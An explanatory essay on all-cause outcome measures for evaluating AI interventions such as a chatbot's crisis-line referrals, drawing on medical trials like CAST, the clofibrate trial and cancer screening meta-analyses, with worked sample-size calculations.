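# All-cause outcome measures for evaluating AI systems that intervene in human lives

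## What it means to count every outcome

An all-cause outcome is one that researchers count regardless of its cause. The standard example comes from medicine, where researchers in many trials count every death among their patients, including deaths with no obvious link to the disease under treatment. The same approach can apply to AI systems that intervene in people's lives by ranking posts, giving advice, alerting doctors or flagging people in crisis. Their makers usually judge them by a single number, such as clicks or alerts raised. An all-cause evaluation would measure how the people affected fared overall.

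### A chatbot and a helpline

Suppose some users of a companion chatbot tell it that they no longer want to be alive. The company that runs the chatbot adds a feature that displays a crisis line's phone number when a message suggests suicidal thinking. The company counts these referrals and treats a rising count as success. This count is the feature's *target metric*, the one outcome its makers mean to change and usually judge it by.

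Although the company is invented, its metric appears in California law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referral notices they issued and describe their protocols. The report is limited to those items, so the state will not learn from it what happened to users after they received a notice.

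A user who is given a crisis line number may ignore it, or may call and get no answer. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, shows that counsellors on 988, the national crisis line, answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, up from 83% when the line opened in July 2022. The rate in individual states ranged from 57% to 100%, so the same referral is more useful in some states than in others.

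A call that gets through may also bring the police. Counsellors can send emergency services without the caller's consent if they judge the danger imminent and nothing milder has worked. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed nearly two million calls and found that counsellors or their centres sent emergency services on 2.0% of them. In 16,402 cases, roughly one call in 120, the dispatch was involuntary. Some of those visits will have saved a life and others will have frightened someone badly for no gain, but the dispatch figures don't separate the two.

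Counting every outcome also means counting any users who stop disclosing distress. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement. In *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, Aubel, Lund and colleagues (2026) gave 250 Californians a list of considerations, and 62% rated it very important to know that the person in crisis would not go to jail. If chatbot users share these fears, some may notice which words bring up the hotline notice and stop using them. This is conjecture, since neither survey covered chatbots. If it does happen, counts of successful and failed referrals would miss it, because a user who stops disclosing distress produces neither.

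All of these are *off-target effects*, which are good or bad effects of an intervention on outcomes other than its target. A good one would be a user seeing the number and ringing her sister instead. An off-target effect that cancels part or all of the intended benefit is a *countervailing harm*.

Nobody wants referrals for their own sake, so the referral count is also a *surrogate outcome*, a quick or cheap measure used in place of the outcome people care about. Medical researchers often use surrogates, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) give estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials have a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. They warn that such trials are typically smaller and shorter, and so give less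 information about harms.

Suicide deaths would be a much better measure than referrals. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, reports that 988 has received 23.3 million contacts. It also cites a study which found that, after the launch, suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% below the number researchers would have expected without it. The comparison relies on a forecast, and other things changed in those years, but it does count deaths. Suicide is still a *cause-specific outcome*, meaning that a death counts only if somebody attributes it to a particular cause. A coroner has to decide whether an overdose was deliberate, whereas a count of deaths from any cause includes the overdose either way.

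### Adding up the effects

The relation between these quantities is simple:

**Total effect = effect on the target + sum of all off-target effects**

The total outcome Y in a group of people is the sum of a target part Y₀ and other parts Y₁ to Yₖ. All the parts must be in the same unit, and no event may be counted in more than one. The difference in Y between a group with the intervention and a comparable group without it is then ΔY = ΔY₀ + ΔY₁ + … + ΔYₖ. This holds whatever the intervention does, because Y is defined as the sum of its parts. The equation is useful because people often report only ΔY₀.

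Referrals can't enter the sum, since there is no way to add a referral to a night in hospital. The company first has to say what the referrals are for. Suppose it settles on fewer nights in hospital because of self-harm, and suppose that six months of records for two comparable groups of users look like this (the figures are invented):

| Nights in hospital per 10,000 users | Without referrals | With referrals | Effect |
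|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm (the target) | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Psychiatric detention after an emergency visit | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Everything else | 340 | 345 | +5 |
| Any cause | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The company could truthfully announce a 20% fall in hospital nights for self-harm, even though its users would have spent exactly as long in hospital as before. The unchanged total rules out the claim that the feature kept people out of hospital. The feature could still be worthwhile, because a night after an overdose and a night in detention are not equally bad, and plenty of people would accept the exchange.

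Something like this may happen with breast cancer screening. Prasad, Lenzer and Newman (2016), in *Cancer screening has never been shown to "save lives"*, cite a summary of the Swiss government's decision not to recommend mammography. For every 1,000 women screened, deaths from breast cancer fall from five to four, while deaths from other causes either stay at 39 or rise to 40. Total deaths drop from 44 to 43 if deaths from other causes stay the same, but remain at 44 if they rise, because one woman has died of something else instead of breast cancer. Telling the two cases apart requires enormous trials.

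Percentage reductions don't add up across causes the way counts do. *Outcome measures in clinical trials of treatments for acute severe haemorrhage* (Brenner, Arribas and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical drug that cuts deaths from bleeding by 25% and doesn't affect other deaths. Its figures imply that bleeding causes 40 of every 100 deaths. The drug reduces those 40 to 30, so total deaths fall from 100 to 90, a cut of only 10%. The overall percentage reduction is the average of the reductions for each cause, weighted by that cause's share of deaths.

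A large benefit on the targeted outcome can look modest in the all-cause total, and a rare harm can be undetectable in it. Brenner and colleagues prefer cause-specific deaths in bleeding trials partly for this reason. *Designing phase 3 sepsis trials*, a paper on trial design in critical care, draws what seems a sensible distinction. Cause-specific deaths are more informative about whether a treatment works as intended, and all-cause deaths are more informative about its net benefit. Evaluators should report both measures when they can get them.

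### Why death is a special case

Unlike almost every other outcome, death is unambiguous, and researchers can count it without determining its cause. A fatal heart attack, a fatal infection and a suicide after a frightening diagnosis each add one death to the total, so nobody has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

Drug regulators rely on counting every death. FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, defines overall survival as the time from randomisation until death from any cause, and describes it as "both an efficacy and a safety endpoint". If a cancer drug shrinks tumours but also poisons patients, both effects count towards the same figure. The agency says it has seen drugs whose toxicity outweighed their action against the tumour. Overall survival still leaves out a good deal, such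 as whether the survivors are in pain.

Most AI systems have no equivalent of all-cause mortality. A maths tutor will very rarely cause or prevent a death, so counting deaths among its pupils would show nothing in any affordable trial. It affects learning, confidence, free time and perhaps honesty, which have no common unit. Broad single measures, such as hospital admission for any reason or a survey question on life satisfaction, are worth having, but each covers only some of the outcomes.

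The practical substitute is an *outcome portfolio*, a set of outcomes that the evaluators fix in advance and that covers the main ways an intervention could help or harm. For the helpline chatbot it might hold:

- calls that reach a counsellor
- hospital admissions for self-harm, and for any cause
- emergency visits that the user did not want
- users' willingness to disclose distress, from a survey outside the chatbot
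- deaths from any cause

Evaluators have to choose the list of outcomes beforehand because anyone who picks outcomes after seeing the results can nearly always find one that improved. A portfolio keeps its outcomes separate and leaves open how much weight each should get, unlike a composite outcome in a clinical trial, which merges several events into one, such as "death or non-fatal stroke".

A count of all deaths includes those that happen in ways nobody foresaw, but a portfolio of measures, however carefully chosen, covers only the outcomes somebody thought to include. This is a reason to include a few broad measures alongside the specific ones.

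In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) observe that researchers who test deployed machine learning often choose outcomes for convenience, because a digital platform already records them. The chatbot company, for example, has a log of every referral but none of police cars. Wilder and Zhou ask such researchers to explain what evidence links their measures to people's welfare, or to consider collecting more.

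### Testing outputs and testing people

Most AI evaluations score a model's outputs on a set of inputs, without observing the people it affects. These output tests can be very broad. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) assembled 809 metrics of how a model might support or undermine someone's psychological, physical and social wellbeing, and ran ten leading models through 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%. The experts' majority verdict agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

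That is useful to know, and a model that fails such a test probably shouldn't be talking to teenagers. But another language model played the user in every conversation. Such a test could establish that the helpline chatbot shows the right number at the right moment, but not whether anyone called the number or what happened next.

To learn that, researchers have to study people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between benchmarks, which assess a model's outputs against fixed test sets, and trials, which assign human participants to different levels of AI access and measure the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. Four ideas from such trials come up repeatedly.

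*Randomisation* means that chance alone decides who gets the intervention. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them is good evidence of an effect.

The *control group* goes without the intervention or gets the usual alternative. Its outcomes stand in for what would have happened without the intervention. If its members also use the AI system, or the company updates the model halfway through, the comparison becomes much less informative about the system's effect.

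A *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. Brenner and colleagues report on 14,923 women who received either the clotting drug tranexamic acid or a placebo within three hours of giving birth. The drug cut deaths from bleeding by 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 47%. It cut deaths from all causes by 17%, but that interval ran from a 34% fall to a 4% rise, so the data are also compatible with no effect on total deaths.

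The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how much people differ on an outcome, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. If pupils' test scores have an SD of 15 points, a tutor that adds 3 points has an effect of 0.2 SD.

### The systems in question

The gap between output and outcome varies with the kind of system. It is clearest with clinical alerts, which predict that a patient is in danger and leave the response to the staff. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022) describes a model that predicted which hospital patients would probably die within a year, so that doctors could offer them a conversation about their wishes. The hospital's team estimated that a correct prediction would save about $8,400 and a mistaken one would cost about $3,300, so the model could be wrong nearly two times in three and still break even. Those savings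 depended on someone having the conversation with the patient. When the team simulated 500 days of hospital work, they found large effects that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Short staffing and early discharge greatly reduced the benefit, and adding an outpatient follow-up recovered much of the loss.

Feed ranking, the ordering of posts on a social media platform, reaches people with no professional in between. Platforms tend to judge it by engagement, meaning clicks, time spent and return visits, but its off-target effects may include changes in mood, sleep, political knowledge or hostility towards other groups. Content moderation keeps certain posts away from people, and the obvious metric is how many offending posts it removes. The people who wrote them may post similar material elsewhere, which is known as *displacement*. Both interventions also change what other users see and say,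 so they may affect a control group on the same platform.

Chatbots and AI tutors work with one person at a time, often for months. A chatbot's makers may look at user ratings or scores on a depression questionnaire, but the conversations could also be replacing time with friends. A tutor's makers may be tempted to measure how well pupils do on practice problems with its help, but parents care about how well they do after they stop using it.

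## What medicine learned from counting all deaths

Medical researchers have tested many treatments that improved their target metric, and a few of those treatments killed people. In some famous trials, researchers discovered the harm by counting every death. In cancer screening, the same method has led to long debate and few firm answers. How well it works depends largely on the size of the benefits and harms compared with the number of people who would have died anyway.

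### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that frequent extra beats go with a fourfold higher death rate. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains the link doctors saw: an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the chamber quivers instead of pumping. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed extra beats to save lives.

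Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed abnormal heart rhythms very well. US regulators had approved both for serious rhythm disturbances, and during the 1980s doctors also gave them to patients with milder ones. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them by the spring of 1989, and adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' tendency to cause rhythm disturbances. Nobody had shown that the drugs prevented deaths, and earlier trials of similar drugs had found no such benefit.

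The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to settle the question. According to the institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could join if they had survived a heart attack and their hearts pumped somewhat weakly. They also had to have at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a portable recorder, with few or no symptoms from them.

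Before randomising anyone, the doctors gave each patient one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) to find one that cut the extra beats by at least 80%. Patients who couldn't tolerate the drugs, or whose extra beats persisted, were not randomised. The others received either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. By the end of March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and randomised 1,727 of them, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Because a drug had already suppressed the extra beats in all 1,727, CAST was an unusually clean test of whether suppressing them saved lives.

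The main outcome was death from arrhythmia, and death from any cause was a secondary one. The investigators planned for 4,400 patients, which would give them 90% *statistical power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in sudden deaths if the effect was real. They also planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit, because they reasoned that no monitoring board would let a harmful trial run long enough to prove the harm. The board, made up of outside experts who would see the results as they came in, asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm. DeMets and Friedman write that its members did not expect to need that boundary.

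In September 1988 the board saw its first figures, which were 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The members had chosen to see the groups only as Drug X and Drug Y. With about 5% of the expected deaths reported, they decided not to find out which was which and to meet again in six months. By January the gap had widened enough for the coordinating centre to alert the institute. The board learned which group was which in March, and in April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. By then 56 of the 730 patients on those drugs had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs had multiplied the death rate by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and caused nearly five extra deaths per hundred patients over an average of ten months.

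The final counts, which include eight patients whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest, break down like this:

| Deaths and cardiac arrests | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not from the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Any cause | 63 | 26 |

Most of the excess deaths in CAST were from arrhythmia, which was the main outcome and what the drugs were supposed to prevent. The table therefore doesn't quite support the claim, sometimes made by people citing CAST, that only all-cause mortality is an adequate measure. Extra beats failed as a surrogate because, although they predicted death, suppressing them did not prevent it. Still, counting only arrhythmia deaths would have missed the 12 additional deaths from other heart problems. Non-fatal events would not have revealed the harm either, since fainting, angina,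 heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

The first trial gave every patient an active drug during the selection phase, so nobody could compare early deaths with a placebo group. The board let the moricizine part continue because few patients had taken that drug and the early results slightly favoured it. In the continued trial, the investigators gave half the new patients a placebo for the first two weeks. By the final count, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine in those two weeks, compared with 3 on placebo. The board stopped that part too in July 1991. An evaluation that starts counting only after unsuitable users have dropped out could miss the worst harms in the same way.

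Slow reporting nearly caused a different mistake, stopping the trial on incomplete data. The 3 and 19 deaths known in September 1988 would have crossed the boundary for harm if the board had applied it. But clinics had not yet reported some deaths, and the true counts at that date, 10 and 22, would not have crossed it. If the board had stopped the trial then, the late reports would have weakened the evidence for that decision.

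Doctors and philosophers still disagree about how much to infer from this. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the result for patients like those in CAST but argues that doctors have wrongly extended it to other heart conditions without direct data. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Holman's argument that the affair was a case of massive sponsorship bias and does not show that statistics are better evidence than mechanisms. Commercial pressure may well explain why so many doctors trusted the mechanism, but it took a randomised comparison to show that they were wrong.

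### Clofibrate

In CAST the harm was large and mostly confined to one cause of death. A trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, better shows why deaths from all causes should be added up. The World Health Organization's investigators gave it to men with high cholesterol and compared them with similar men who did not get it. Non-fatal heart attacks became less common on the drug, but deaths did not. CrossFit's *The WHO Trial*, which summarises the 1978 results, gives 36 fatal heart attacks with clofibrate and 34 without, and 162 deaths from any cause with the drug and 127 without.

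The investigators kept following the men after treatment ended. *W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) reported that after an average of 9.6 years, the treated group had 25% more deaths, with an excess in all three participating centres. No single disease accounted for the excess. The treated men had more deaths from heart disease, stroke, cancer and other major illnesses, but most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A researcher who checked the causes one at a time could easily have dismissed each difference, even though together they added up to a clear excess.

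The investigators could not tell from the total why more men taking clofibrate had died, though. The excess was unrelated to how far a man's cholesterol had fallen or how long he had taken the drug. They considered whether clofibrate was toxic, whether lowering cholesterol was itself dangerous and, as a remote possibility, whether the excess was due to chance. These explanations have very different implications for other drugs. *Assessing possible hazards of reducing serum cholesterol*, a later review of the trials and observational studies, found no evidence that lowering cholesterol raises deaths from any cause except one kind of stroke, and attributed clofibrate's side effects to the drug itself.

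The excess also stopped growing. *WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease with clofibrate* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1984) reports on another four years of follow-up, during which the untreated group had nine more deaths than the treated group. Over the whole 13 years, the treated group had 70 more deaths, an excess of 11%. Anyone who looked only at the 13-year total would have seen less than half the percentage increase described in the 1980 report.

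### The dispute over cancer screening

Screening is a harder case, because any one cancer causes only a small share of deaths. Prasad and his co-authors argued in 2016 that researchers should nevertheless judge screening by total deaths. One of their main examples is the Minnesota Colon Cancer Control Study, in which researchers assigned some participants to a yearly stool test for hidden blood and followed everyone for 30 years. Subtracting the bowel cancer deaths from the totals gives the middle row:

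| Deaths per 10,000 people | Yearly test | No test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 128 | 192 | −64 |
| Everything else | 6,983 | 6,917 | +66 |
| Any cause | 7,111 | 7,109 | +2 |

In the screening trial, bowel cancer deaths fell by a third, but total deaths did not fall. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the trial may have been too small to detect the benefit in total deaths, or that screening may have caused other deaths that offset it.

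Low power is part of the explanation. Each group had about 15,500 people, so a rough 95% interval for the difference in total deaths is 100 fewer to 100 more per 10,000. That range easily includes a true saving of 64 or a true loss of 64. Prasad and his co-authors estimate that the trial would have needed to be about five times as large to have a good chance of detecting the saving.

Off-target deaths are plausible too. A positive test leads to further tests and sometimes to surgery, and each step carries some risk. Prasad and his co-authors point to prostate screening, where false alarms contribute to more than a million biopsies a year, a few of which put men in hospital or kill them. Men diagnosed with prostate cancer are also more likely to have a heart attack or kill themselves in the following year, and many of their tumours would never have caused symptoms.

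A third explanation is the length of follow-up, which doesn't require screening to have caused any harm. Everyone in a trial eventually dies, so people whom screening saves from bowel cancer are later counted as deaths from other causes. In *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*, Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019) simulated a one-off bowel examination, assuming that screening itself never killed anyone. After 30 years, screening had prevented five bowel cancer deaths per 1,000 people, but total deaths were lower by only one per 1,000. After 45 years everyone in both groups had died, so the difference was zero, even though the screened group had lived a total of 41 more years per 1,000 people. By the end of the Minnesota follow-up, 71% of participants had died, so much of the benefit missing from its total death count could have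 disappeared in the same way.

### Who decides what someone died of

Because total deaths are such an insensitive measure, the obvious alternative is to count deaths from the target cancer. Someone must then assign a cause to each death, and Heijnsdijk and colleagues describe two ways screening can distort that assignment.

*Slippery linkage* occurs when screening, or the treatment that follows it, causes a death that is attributed to something else. Suppose a man has surgery for a tumour found by screening, and the surgery leads to a fatal heart attack some weeks later. If his death certificate lists heart disease as the cause, the count of cancer deaths will not include his, and screening will look better than it is.

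*Sticky diagnosis* biases the count of cancer deaths against screening. More people in the screened group are diagnosed with the target cancer, including some whose tumours were harmless. When one of them dies and the cause is unclear, a doctor may be more inclined to attribute the death to the cancer. In the unscreened group, the doctor would attribute the same death to another cause, because nobody knew about the tumour.

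Nobody can say in general which of the two is larger. All-cause mortality avoids both, which is probably the best argument for collecting it even in trials too small to detect a benefit.

### The 2023 meta-analysis and a reply

In 2023, Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues compared total deaths with and without screening for six common tests in *Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests*, using 18 trials with 2.1 million participants. Only sigmoidoscopy, a camera examination of the lower bowel, showed a statistically significant benefit. It cut total deaths by an estimated 2%, with a confidence interval from a 5% reduction to no reduction. For mammography and stool tests, the best estimate was no change. For colonoscopy, prostate testing and lung scans, it was a fall of 1% to 3% that could easily be due to chance. Bretthauer and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support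 the claim that common screening tests save lives, except possibly for sigmoidoscopy. They did not recommend abandoning screening, and they acknowledged that no single trial had been large enough to show an effect on total deaths.

They also converted the results into days of life, but their figure of 110 days for sigmoidoscopy is much less trustworthy than the 2% fall in deaths. It comes from multiplying that 2% by the 15 years of follow-up. Most participants in both groups survived all 15 years, so 2% fewer deaths cannot have made the average life 2% longer. About 15 in every 100 unscreened people died during follow-up, and preventing 2% of those deaths spares 3 people in 1,000. Even if each gained the full 15 years, the average gain within the follow-up would be about 16 days. The simulation by Heijnsdijk and colleagues gives about 15 days per person over a lifetime.

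Even the 2% is probably partly luck, because random variation in unrelated deaths can exaggerate the benefit of screening as easily as hide it. In the pooled sigmoidoscopy trials that Bretthauer and colleagues used, the two groups were almost the same size and the screened group had 408 fewer deaths. Bowel cancer accounted for only 166 of that difference, and it is hard to see how examining the lower bowel could have prevented the other 242 deaths. Prasad and colleagues also found an unexplained difference in the largest American trial of lung scans, where the scanned group had 87 fewer lung cancer deaths but 123 fewer deaths overall. Without the extra 36, the fall in total deaths was no longer statistically significant.

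Stracci, Martinelli and colleagues (2024), in *About cancer screenings and saving lives*, published a reply. They object that Bretthauer and colleagues drew a strong conclusion from trials without the power to support it, and followed participants for too short a time. They cite an American trial of screening for several cancers, in which total deaths showed a small but significant fall after 17 years that had not been present after 11. (Waiting longer helps only up to a point, as the simulation shows.)

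They also object that the trials compared people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they had the tests. In the colonoscopy trial only about 40% of those invited took part, and in an American sigmoidoscopy trial 47% of the control group had a bowel examination anyway. Both problems shrink the measured benefits and harms of screening, so they don't by themselves show which would be larger.

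Stracci and colleagues also compare screening with seat belts, which people say save lives without expecting them to prevent strokes. The comparison is fair when it comes to dilution, since very few people can benefit from a test for one cancer. It is less helpful for off-target deaths, because screening, unlike wearing a seat belt, can lead to a biopsy. Stracci and colleagues ultimately accept all-cause mortality as a complementary measure in studies that are large enough.

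### Counting the other deaths separately

If screening prevents cancer deaths but leaves the total unchanged, deaths from other causes must have risen. In *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for that rise in 17 trials from the 2023 meta-analysis, with 1.3 million participants. After they excluded deaths from each trial's target cancer, the remaining death rate was 0.2% higher with screening, with a 95% interval from 0.5% lower to 0.9% higher. They infer "with reasonable confidence" that where screening reduces deaths from its target cancer, it saves lives.

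Whether 0.9% is small enough depends on how much benefit there is to cancel. Suppose the target cancer causes a share *s* of all deaths, and screening cuts those deaths by a fraction *r*. The saving is *r* × *s* of all deaths. Other causes make up the remaining 1 − *s*, so they cancel the saving exactly if they rise by

**break-even rise = r × s / (1 − s)**

Bowel cancer caused 3.5% of deaths in the control groups of the bowel trials. Cutting bowel cancer deaths by 20% would prevent 0.7% of all deaths, and a rise of about 0.7% in deaths from other causes would cancel that gain. The table gives this break-even rise for each cancer, assuming the same 20% cut. The last column shows the result of pooling Lei and colleagues' published death counts separately for each cancer, with the same kind of pooling they used.

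| Target cancer | Share of control-group deaths | Break-even rise in other deaths | Change in other deaths, that cancer's trials only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel | 3.5% | 0.7% | +0.4% (−0.4% to +1.3%) |
| Prostate | 4.0% | 0.8% | −0.3% (−2.1% to +1.6%) |
| Breast | 8.2% | 1.8% | +1.3% (−1.9% to +4.6%) |
| Lung | 25.6% | 6.9% | +5.4% (−3.8% to +15.5%) |

The overall upper limit of 0.9% is well below the break-even rise for breast and lung cancer, which rules out full cancellation of the benefit of screening for those cancers. The limit is slightly above the break-even rise for bowel and prostate cancer, so full cancellation remains possible there, but only if the true rise is near the top of the interval. Partial cancellation is more plausible. A true rise of 0.2%, the best estimate, would remove a bit over a quarter of the benefit of bowel screening.

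This reassurance about breast and lung cancer relies on pooling, which assumes that a stool test, a mammogram and a lung scan have about the same effect on other deaths. There is no strong reason why they should. For example, radiotherapy for breast cancer may damage the heart, and bowel screening involves no such treatment. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their trials showed no more variation than chance would produce, but the intervals in the last column are wide enough that fairly large differences could go unnoticed. For each cancer in the table, its own trials are not enough to rule out the possibility that added deaths from other causes fully cancel the benefit of screening.

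The 20% is also a round number. In Minnesota the yearly test cut bowel cancer deaths by a third, which raises the break-even point to about 0.9%, at the edge of the pooled interval. A test with a weaker effect would have a lower break-even point, so less harm would be enough to cancel its benefit.

The 2025 analysis makes it unlikely that off-target deaths cancel the whole benefit of screening, and very unlikely that they do so for every test. It is much more informative than another comparison of total deaths would have been. But it doesn't prove that each test saves lives, and the margin is small for bowel and prostate screening.

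### When to make total deaths the main outcome

All-cause mortality works best as the main outcome when trial participants are at high risk and the targeted condition causes a large share of their deaths. In the placebo group of CAST, 16 of the 26 deaths and cardiac arrests were from arrhythmia, so unrelated deaths hardly diluted the comparison. In the bowel screening trials, more than 96% of deaths were from causes other than bowel cancer. Heijnsdijk and colleagues estimate that detecting a fall in total deaths would take about 40,000 people per group for lung screening of heavy smokers, and 600,000 for bowel screening.

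The case for counting all deaths is also strong when an intervention could plausibly kill people in ways that nobody can list or trace. This is true of powerful drugs and major surgery, and may be true of some hospital AI systems that influence the treatment of very sick patients. A list of suspected side effects would have been little use with clofibrate, because the extra deaths were scattered across several diseases. Doubts about the cause of death also strengthen the case, especially if the doctors who assign causes know which treatment a patient had.

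A trial must also run long enough for the benefit to appear but end before most participants have died of something else. For bowel screening, Heijnsdijk and colleagues put this window at 15 to 20 years. If a trial has to run longer, years of life lived are a better measure than the number of deaths, since a death delayed by ten years still counts as one death.

When the participants are mostly healthy and the target is a rare cause of death, counting all deaths mostly adds noise. A result of "no difference" could then mean that the intervention is useful, useless or mildly harmful. Researchers do better to make deaths from the target cause the main outcome and count all other deaths separately. They can then compare the upper limit of any rise in other deaths with the break-even point, where the rise would cancel the benefit. They should still publish total deaths, because the total would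 reveal a harm as large as the one in CAST.

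## The statistics of broad outcomes

In the Minnesota screening trial, screening clearly reduced deaths from bowel cancer, but thousands of unrelated deaths hid that benefit in the all-cause total. Evaluators can work out beforehand how serious this problem will be. If an all-cause measure would require more people than exist, they have to measure several narrower outcomes and weigh them against each other, or use a surrogate and hope that it tracks what they care about.

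### How many people a trial needs

Take an outcome that each person either has or doesn't have, such as dying within a year. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups. With the usual settings it is:

**n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the control and treated groups expected to have the outcome. The part in square brackets measures how much the two counts would vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

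The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional significance threshold, at which 5% of trials of a useless treatment will still find an effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the trial would miss a real effect of the planned size one time in five. *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, gives 1.28 for 90% power, which requires about a third more people.

For bowel cancer deaths in Minnesota, p₁ is 0.0192 and p₂ is 0.0128, and the formula gives about 6,000 people per group. Suppose that screening prevents these 64 deaths per 10,000 people and has no other effect. The rates of death from any cause are then 0.7109 and 0.7045, and the formula gives about 79,000 people per group. The trial had about 15,500 per group, which was more than enough to detect the difference in bowel cancer deaths but only about a fifth of the number needed to detect the difference in deaths from any cause.

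Suppose a chatbot feature cuts its users' risk of suicide by 10%. This figure is invented, so the results below are only an illustration. The death rates are the American ones for 2024, from Drapeau and McIntosh's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), a data sheet published by the National Council for Suicide Prevention. The calculation assumes that users die at the same rates as everyone else and that the feature affects no other deaths.

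| Outcome over one year | Rate per 100,000 without the feature | Rate with it | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, all ages | 14.4 | 13.0 | 10.3 million |
| Death from any cause, all ages | 903.4 | 902.0 | 676 million |
| Suicide, ages 15–24 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 11.3 million |
| Death from any cause, ages 15–24 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 60 million |

Two groups of 676 million people would total about four times the population of the United States. Counting all deaths instead of only suicides increases the required sample size much less among young people, because they rarely die of other causes. When deaths are rare, counting all of them multiplies the required sample size by roughly one over the target cause's share of deaths. Suicide causes 1.6% of all American deaths, but 20% of deaths among Americans aged 15 to 24.

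These are crude rates, meaning deaths divided by people. Official summaries often lead with an age-adjusted rate, which *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports as 722.1 per 100,000. An age-adjusted rate describes a population with a standard mix of ages, so it is useful for comparing years but wrong for predicting how many deaths a trial will record.

A company could shrink the trial by studying people at higher risk. If it enrolled only users whose yearly risk of suicide was 1% (another invented figure), it would need about 148,000 people per group to detect a 10% cut. It could also measure a more common outcome. CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury*, a page of official US statistics, lists 616,000 emergency department visits for self-harm, or roughly 180 per 100,000 people. Detecting a 10% fall in these visits would take about 820,000 people per group,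 if each visit is by a different person.

Real trials usually need more people than the formula gives. If half of those offered the feature never use it, the average effect halves and the required number quadruples. Cost is another obstacle in medicine. Prasad and his co-authors estimate that a screening trial large enough to measure total deaths would cost more than $1 billion, and suggest running such trials inside national patient registries to reduce the cost. A chatbot company can randomise millions of users for almost nothing, but it won't learn who has died unless someone links its accounts to death records.

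Trials that measure scores need far fewer people than trials that measure rare events. For an outcome measured in SDs, the formula for the number of people per group reduces to 15.68 divided by the square of the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes about 390 people per group, 0.1 SD about 1,570, and 0.05 SD about 6,270. This is one reason researchers testing chatbots and tutors tend to measure questionnaire or test scores.

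### When the effect changes over time

The formula treats a trial as a single comparison on a single date. Screening's effect on the number of deaths builds up over years and then fades, so Heijnsdijk and colleagues simulated it year by year. They modelled 10 million people eligible for each of three programmes: yearly lung scans for heavy smokers, mammograms every two years, and a one-off examination of the lower bowel. They then calculated how large and how long a trial would have to be for the expected difference in deaths to be statistically significant.

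| Screening for | Smallest group to detect fewer deaths from that cancer | Smallest group to detect fewer deaths in total | When the total would show it | Average life gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 2,000 | 40,000 | Years 11–13 | 71 days |
| Breast cancer | 6,000 | Over 300,000 | Years 16–26 | 32 days |
| Bowel cancer | 8,000 | 600,000 | Years 15–20 | 15 days |

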